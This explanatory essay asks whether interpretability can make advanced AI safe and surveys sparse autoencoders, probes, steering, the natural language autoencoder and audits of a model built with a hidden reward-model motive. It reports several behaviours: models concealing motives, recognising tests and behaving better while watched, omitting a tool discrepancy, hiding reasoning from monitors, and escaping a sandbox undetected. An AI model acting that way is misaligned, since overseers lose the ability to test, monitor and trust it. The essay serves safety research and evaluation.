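# The belief that interpretability alone will make advanced AI safe

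## What does "looking inside" an AI model mean, and who says it will make AI safe?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Most tests of a model look at its inputs and outputs, but interpretability researchers try to explain its behaviour from the numbers it computes in between. Many people believe that once we can look inside a model, we can make it safe. This belief has reached policy as well as research. In 2023 a large venture capital firm told two governments that seeing inside models was no longer a problem, as part of a case against regulation. The researchers most enthusiastic about interpretability claim much less than this, though they do claim that it is more than an interesting science.

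### Why people call a trained network a black box

An ordinary program does what it does because somebody wrote it that way. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained what every number in it meant and roughly what changing one would do. This example comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI.

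Nobody can do the same for a large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots. Its developers choose an architecture, a large body of text and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Nobody picks the individual weights, and no record explains them. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who helped start the field, often says these systems are grown more than built. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats the phrase and compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener arranges the light, water and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape that results.

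"Black box" is a slightly odd name for an AI model, because anyone who has the weights can read every number in the network. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean. Some critics also think the phrase makes chatbots sound more mysterious than they are. *The Black Box Myth*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that a model responds to text by generating similar text, and that people understand that part perfectly well. But it accepts Amodei's description of the inner workings of the connected neurons, which are what interpretability studies.

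### From Dallas to Austin

Amodei's own example is useful for learning the vocabulary. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas should answer Austin. The natural way to reach that answer is to first identify the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The model starts by turning each piece of the question into a long list of numbers. In each layer, it multiplies these lists by its weights and mixes them together. The last layer produces a score for every possible next word, and Austin has the highest. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. It computes new activations for each question, using the same weights every time. Researchers mostly study the activations. In the terms of *If Anyone Builds It*, they ask what the AI is thinking and leave aside the harder question of why.

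Texas should be represented somewhere in the list, and the simplest guess is that one neuron, meaning one position in the list, goes up whenever Texas is relevant. Early work on image models, between about 2014 and 2020, gave some support to this kind of guess. Amodei recalls a neuron that detected cars, partly based on whether wheel detectors were active lower in the picture. When he and his colleagues turned to language models, they found a few similarly clear neurons, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

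Their explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The activations of a thousand neurons can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. That space has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at any moment, the overlaps do little harm to the model's predictions, but they make it much harder to interpret the network one neuron at a time.

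So the unit of study becomes the *feature*: a pattern of activations, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something a person can name. To find features, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a sum. Call the list of activations *h*. The autoencoder looks for directions *d* and amounts *f* such that

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

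with far more directions than there are neurons, and with nearly all the amounts at zero for any given input. The training procedure penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing *h* badly and also for using too many directions at once. Nothing in it supplies names. Somebody has to look at the passages that make a given *f* large and propose a label, and because there are millions of features, researchers now hand much of that work to another AI model. One of the labels Amodei mentions is "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". Another might be "Texas".

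Once researchers have identified features, they can study how one leads to another. A group of features that work together in this way is a *circuit*. Amodei describes a small piece of step-by-step reasoning in which a "located within" circuit makes the Dallas feature trigger the Texas feature, and another circuit makes "Austin" follow from "Texas" and "capital". He adds that people have so far found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions.

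Two simpler tools don't require a circuit. One is a *probe*, which can test whether a model is representing a concept such as Texas. A researcher collects activations from sentences that involve Texas and from sentences that don't, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations that is positive for one group and negative for the other. A probe for "harmful intent" could in principle serve as a safety monitor, but it can detect only what someone thought to train it on.

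In *steering*, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to *h*. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the Dallas example, a researcher could replace the Texas pattern with one for California. If the answer changed to Sacramento, that would be good evidence that the Texas step was producing the answer, not merely accompanying it.

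All this belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch in which researchers try to work out a network's internal steps in detail, as one would reverse-engineer a machine. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defined it more loosely in an interview with Wiblin as using the internals of a model to understand it. *Explainable AI* is an older and wider effort to give people reasons for a model's outputs, such as why a bank's system turned down a mortgage, often without tracing the actual computation. Such a reason may satisfy a customer even if it poorly describes what the network did.

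### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that interpretability will make AI safe, they may mean any of the following:

1. Interpretability is enough. Once we can read what goes on inside models, we can make them safe.
2. Interpretability is the only reliable route. Without it, nobody can be confident that an advanced model is safe.
3. Interpretability is useful. It gives developers information that other methods miss, and so improves the odds.

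The claim that interpretability is the only route to safe AI is easily confused with the claim that interpretability is enough. The first claim means that AI can't be made safe without interpretability, but it leaves open whether interpretability would make AI safe.

The usual argument that interpretability is the only route to safe AI starts from deception. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, depend on the model's behaviour. A model clever enough to deceive its testers could behave well for as long as the tests last. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist: how they answer may be informative, but it would be foolish to rely on it. White-box methods, which use a model's activations or weights, look like the solution because internal computation seems much harder for a model to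 fake than an answer.

### "Resolved"

The boldest statements on record came from investors. In November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter of protest. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included the heads of the software company Replit, the AI company Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen also signed. The firm also sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models.

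According to If Anyone Builds It, both documents contained the same sentence, which said that advocates of AI safety rules often allude to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, gave a close variant of the sentence to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, writing that recent advances "have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

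Casado's statement also shows why the sentence was included. He argued that open-source software is secure because thousands or even millions of people can check every line and find the flaws. That is a reasonable argument about software, but an open AI model consists mostly of weights, and even a million people inspecting them would find very little. The argument applies to AI only if somebody has made the weights readable, so his statement depended on that having been done.

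Nobody had done so, and the firm did not name the advances it had in mind. Anthropic had published a result in October 2023 that might have fitted the description, but it concerned a language model with only one layer. The following May, MacDiarmid, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) reported features from a commercial model and recalled that a major worry at the time of the earlier result had been that the method might not work on large models at all.

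Nanda, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability lead, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that no reasonable misinterpretation could excuse it. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's polemic against the firm's later campaign over a Californian AI bill, quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". In 2024 Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had done early work on sparse autoencoders, expressed the common view that it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work.

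The people behind the claim then gave it up. Carmack said he had not proofread the statement he signed. He called it "clearly incorrect", adding, "but I don't care much about that issue". Casado admitted when pressed that it was untrue. Lovely noted that Casado still had the statement pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months later. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no correction sent to either government.

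On the scale above, this is an extreme form of the claim that interpretability is enough, since the firm said the work was finished and based a guarantee on it. The firm's claim was false when it was made, and at least two of the people who signed it eventually said so.

### What Amodei claims

Amodei's case is far more careful. He heads a company that builds AI models, so his statement that nobody understands them is an embarrassing admission. He holds that many of the risks of AI, including deception and misuse, result from this opacity and would be much easier to deal with if models were interpretable. To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, but users find "jailbreaks", tricks that get round the refusal. At present the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. If people could look inside, he writes, "we might be able to systematically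 block all jailbreaks", and also find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. This is a large hope, but he presents it only as a possibility.

He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of faults in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. The scan would work alongside existing methods for training and aligning models, as diagnosis works alongside treatment. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability getting that far within five to ten years of April 2025, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic set itself an earlier, less ambitious target of using interpretability to reliably detect *most* model problems by 2027.

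Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the scan might well come several years after the systems that most need scanning. He recognizes this, which is why he speaks of a race. He asks for more researchers, for rules that make companies disclose how they test their models, and for controls on chip exports to China. He hopes the controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. He does not want a law that requires companies to perform the scans, saying the practice is so undeveloped that it isn't clear what such a law should ask for.

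Amodei never says in the essay that interpretability is enough. In the tenth footnote he explicitly says that he means it to work along with other techniques, and that he does not intend to imply it is the only tool for reducing risk. He returned to the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026 with a longer essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where interpretability is again one defence among several, along with better training, monitoring of models in use, and legislation.

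He therefore belongs with those who call interpretability useful, though his view is the strongest in that group. On deception, he comes close to claiming that interpretability is the only route. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and he thinks that if a model is dangerous, interpretability is the most likely source of hard evidence.

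In 2025 Nanda published an argument against the view that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He was responding to Amodei's essay, which he first read as taking that view. After a closer reading, he decided that Amodei had not explicitly said this, corrected his text and apologised. He added that he had once held the view himself. He gave it up because he thinks reading a model's internals has deep problems of its own, and he now wants interpretability to be one part of a portfolio of methods.

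### The other enthusiasts

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes the most confident of the serious cases in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). Its researchers want to find problems in a model, trace them to their causes and "make surgical edits to robustly fix them". Their main example is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off. Goodfire argues that with good debugging tools, they could have traced that feeling to a specific change inside the model.

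Some of the reasons for optimism are good ones. A biologist has to work with imperfect measurements, whereas an interpretability researcher can record every activation and repeat any experiment at will. Models also turn out to have more order in them than one might fear: Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. And the field is tiny, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers in the world on the company's guess, so that more money and people might change a lot. None of this shows that surgical repair will work on the faults that matter most. Goodfire concedes that success "is not guaranteed" and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour anyone will ever be able to explain. A firm with a product to sell has every reason to be hopeful in public, which makes the concession worth more than the hope.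 (Amodei has an interest too, and declares it: Anthropic means to use interpretability for commercial advantage.)

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect advanced AI to go very badly. They are still fans of interpretability research, and once told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way. They guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. In If Anyone Builds It, they write that understanding what AIs are thinking would be enormously helpful but "not a full solution", because reading a mind does not automatically let you shape it as you like.

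### Why people hear the strongest version

The belief that interpretability alone will make advanced AI safe is common, but no prominent researcher appears to argue for it. The closest to an exception is LeCun, who signed the letter to Biden, but Carmack's explanation suggests that a signature on that letter may not reflect a considered view.

The belief probably comes partly from publicity. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) complained that Anthropic promoted each of its interpretability papers with posts announcing groundbreaking progress, then added a reminder that work remained. He blamed this for a viral claim that interpretability would be solved and models would be safe, and suspected that it had also led to the Andreessen Horowitz sentence. Commenters replied that the investors had made their own error, and that Anthropic's researchers had plainly said how much was left to do. Casper largely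 agreed, but still asked where the public had got the idea. His suspicion about Andreessen Horowitz remains a conjecture, but it is more plausible that publicity influenced the wider public. For instance, Olah gave the New York Times a measured assessment in May 2024, saying that many challenges lay ahead but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", and a hurried reader is likely to remember only the second part.

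Emphasis can have the same effect. Amodei compares interpretability to a scan and describes a race in the body of his essay, but he puts the sentence denying that interpretability is the only tool in a footnote. Even Nanda, who works on interpretability, took the essay to make a stronger claim than it did, so it is understandable if other readers do too. Academics also use this kind of emphasis. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, has the heading "Interpretability is the Key to AI Leadership", which suggests that nothing else is needed.

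Goodfire's talk of debugging suggests a comparison with ordinary software. A programmer who finds the faulty line is usually close to fixing the bug, because she can change that line directly. Someone who finds the Texas feature in a language model has a label for a pattern of activations, but the pattern is produced by billions of weights that nobody wrote.

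## What has looking inside models found so far?

Researchers can test interpretability by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether people who haven't been told what the fault is can find it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, and researchers have since reused its faulty model.

### A fault planted on purpose

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained a fault into the model in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, on the biases of reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, which pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including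 a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate in them and a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The resulting model had dozens of odd habits with one motive behind them, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. To win, an auditor had to find that motive, not just a habit such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe.

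Auditors did find it, but Anthropic had given them a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise but points out in a footnote that some solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", meaning a search by meaning instead of exact wording.

A later version of the exercise, with an AI agent as the auditor, supports this. The agent could win when it had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but it failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder had been working as a complicated way to look up incriminating text. That is still useful to developers, who have their own training data and may well want to search it. But searching text is different from inferring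 a motive from a model's activations, and it would not help with a fault that no particular document had caused.

### The simple probe that won

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

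The baseline, a simple method that a more complex one should beat, was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations. The researchers fitted it to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using about 4,000 labelled requests. The other method also used a weighted sum, but of only one or a few of the autoencoder's features at a time instead of the raw activations.

The team expected the features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe built from a few meaningful features has less opportunity to. They tested both methods on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also added decoys, which paired harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as to repeat it in capitals.

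The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. About twenty features combined could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team fed it the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

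It matters that the autoencoder did worse than a linear probe, because a probe needs only labelled examples and very little computing, while an autoencoder takes far more computing to train. Researchers hoped the autoencoder would find the model's own concepts without labels, and that safety work could use those concepts. The activations plainly contained information about harmful intent, but the autoencoder did not isolate it.

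Smith and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the values of whoever does the labelling. In that case, the autoencoder might be working as intended and still be the wrong tool.

The features did help in one way, by showing the team that all the questions in an early version of the training data were harmless, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, which tilts the comparison slightly against autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for this kind of flaw in data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers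 had found a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, raises a more basic doubt. Its authors built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well without having found most of the real parts. (Goodfire now argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, according to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. If so, there may have been less to untangle in the first place.)

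### Turning activations into sentences

Despite these results, autoencoders can still be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's work, Nanda (2025) said they were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. They performed worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for, so a better tool for open-ended searching would be valuable. In May 2026 Anthropic published one, the natural language autoencoder. It produces sentences where a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that somebody has to label. It works as follows:

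1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record its activations *h* at one token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. A second copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
3. A third copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. Call its attempt *ĥ*.
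4. The error is the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

A description that leaves out something important gives the reconstructor less to work with, so the descriptions should become more informative over many rounds. The method doesn't require anyone to supply the correct description, which nobody knows.

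A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the description is true or even readable, because the two copies could end up using a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary English summaries, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

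Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the summaries after researchers asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The verbalizer therefore began by learning from one model's guesses about another's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They measure success as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The test with artificial data is a reason not to read too much into such scores, though it involved a different kind of autoencoder. Anthropic's uses of the descriptions are better evidence.

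### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

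The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most persuasive case in the paper because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that the researchers could check.

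A second case is harder to judge. Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate technique, which traces how features influence an output, supported that account.

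The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They may be right, but this conclusion depends on when a few words appeared in the output of a tool that is known to produce false details.

False claims were common in the descriptions, and further training did not reduce them. When the researchers gave the model a couplet about a carrot and a hungry rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

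Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These rules are sensible, but they come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model suspects. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could in principle infer a plausible thought that the activations do not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do that.

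The researchers took a description of the model's activations partway through the rabbit poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Still, the result is evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

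### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful. In one, Claude discovers that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and researchers check whether it tries blackmail. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

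According to Google DeepMind, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing the tests. Anthropic's researchers responded by steering the model. They recorded its activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real, and used the difference to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. Hua, who worked on a similar project, recounts that they also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for "AI safety".

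The model then mentioned being tested less often, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports an increase only "in some cases". The autoencoder features did no better than the simple difference between a pair of prompts, and Nanda said the field's years of ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this purpose.

The 8% has another possible explanation. The pattern the researchers suppressed might have included something besides test awareness, and removing it might have made the model behave worse than it ever would in real use. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. It is hard to rule out because nobody has a full account of what the pattern contains.

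Steering Sonnet 4.5 reduced the suspicions that the model voiced. Natural language autoencoders let Anthropic look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

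To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's shorter account, gives the main figures:

| Setting | Responses with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
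| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never voiced suspicion. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said that it was being tested. The measure tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away.

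This suggests that the descriptions reflect something real, but the percentages do not estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. Counting a response if any of 50 descriptions qualifies is arbitrary. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had openly stated. Even descriptions taken right beside the open statements showed no sign of awareness, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

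Evaluation awareness has continued to increase. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 expresses it significantly more than earlier models, and that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

### A second attempt at the planted motive

Anthropic also had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit the faulty Haiku model. The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, so an auditor without access to the faulty model's training data would have to find the motive in the model itself.

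With natural language autoencoders, the auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, examined the autoencoder's descriptions and found one that linked the habit to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive.

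This is progress on the 2025 exercise, because the auditor did not need to find the incriminating documents. But it still failed at least 85% of the time, on a model whose makers had planted the motive. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer picked up specific habits but not the idea of reward models. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but the change favours the kind of tool they were testing.

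When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the Oxford paper almost immediately. The new tool did not help in that setting, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team said it would instead work on specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and judge its progress by whether those methods did something useful.

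Disappointment was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by making their reconstructions more accurate with fewer features, but later felt that this work had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Some reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what that part was doing. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long written reasoning and work as an agent in complicated environments.

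The team also saw new opportunities. Models had begun to show behaviour, such as evaluation awareness, that researchers could previously only speculate about, and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 suggested that even a very partial understanding could be useful. The team replied "Maybe?" to the objection that it was just giving up. It conceded that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but thought the new approach more likely to help advanced AI go well. It still wanted some researchers to pursue the more ambitious goal.

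Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey begins with why interpretability is urgently needed. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write as they reason, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that continues, monitors will need to look at activations directly. AI systems, including Claude, have also carried out cyberattacks on real people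 and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

The change came shortly before 2027, Anthropic's target date for using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems. Amodei attached no particular test to that goal, so outsiders have to judge progress from results like the ones above. Anthropic's tools have helped explain several real faults and have revealed suspicions that a model did not state. But an auditor that finds one planted motive about one time in seven is far from reliable.

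## Can looking inside show that a model is safe?

A developer who is about to release a model needs to show that it has no faults, which is a different task from finding one. Behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers on every test. The two must behave differently on some input, since a model that behaved safely on every possible input would be safe, but the difference may appear only in a situation that the testers couldn't stage. Looking inside might reveal it sooner, if internal computation really is harder to fake than an answer.

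### Black-box methods are getting weaker

This argument became more pressing in 2026. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on had weakened, some faster than AISI had expected.

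The researchers measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while no model the researchers had tested before got past about six minutes. A model that can solve problems this way gives a monitor less reasoning to read. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when the researchers asked them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

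In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it escaped undetected in about one in six runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

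Models also suspect that they are being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. As with Opus 4.6, the suspicion need not appear in the model's written reasoning. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a Mythos model that behaved as if it had recognised a test, though its reasoning showed no trace of this. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects this recognition to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

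All this makes a good case for adding white-box methods. It doesn't make those methods any more reliable than they were.

### Nanda's objections

Nanda accepts that a clever model could fool behavioural tests. But he argued in May 2025 that people who stress this hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability also fails. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor".

Nanda first points to the limits of the tools. Superposition can hide important features, and sparse autoencoders recover them imperfectly. Researchers can misread the features they recover, or explain only a fraction of what the model does. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Nanda thinks researchers can probably scale the methods up, but only with a lot of help from other AI models, which will make their own mistakes.

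No one can measure how much the tools miss, because there is no ground truth for what a real network is computing. The nearest substitute is to plant faults in a model and see whether auditors find them. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view in May 2026, wrote that auditors can usually find a hidden goal when somebody has designed it into a model and the model can report on it. Taylor also suspected that researchers were playing on "easy-mode". A goal that arose by accident in a more capable model might be much harder to find, and no one would know that the auditors had missed it.

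Another problem is that models seem to contain both clean structure that people can follow and a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that an ability as important as deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its internal computation so that particular tools couldn't read it, though Nanda thinks this would be harder than faking an answer.

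The objection most relevant to safety is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers learn something important if they find a circuit that produces deception, but if they find none, they may have missed one that exists. Nanda is fairly hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks that failing to show this "tells us little".

Nanda concludes that neither kind of method would be highly reliable against a superintelligent system, where "highly reliable" loosely means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Nanda adds the major caveat that his forecast is about research by humans. He says he cannot reason about what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, which he considers reasonably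 likely before superintelligence. They might find a breakthrough, or inspect every feature of a model one by one.

### Would 99.9% be enough?

Nanda asked whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One commenter on his argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that covered more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that people had tried to explain.

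Nanda distrusted the percentages. Even a very accurate autoencoder would not be enough, because a feature's exact strength can carry information that its label leaves out. He also wasn't sure what might emerge from combining many rules of thumb that each made sense alone. He thought such a system could plausibly help, but his main objection was that he doubted anyone could build it.

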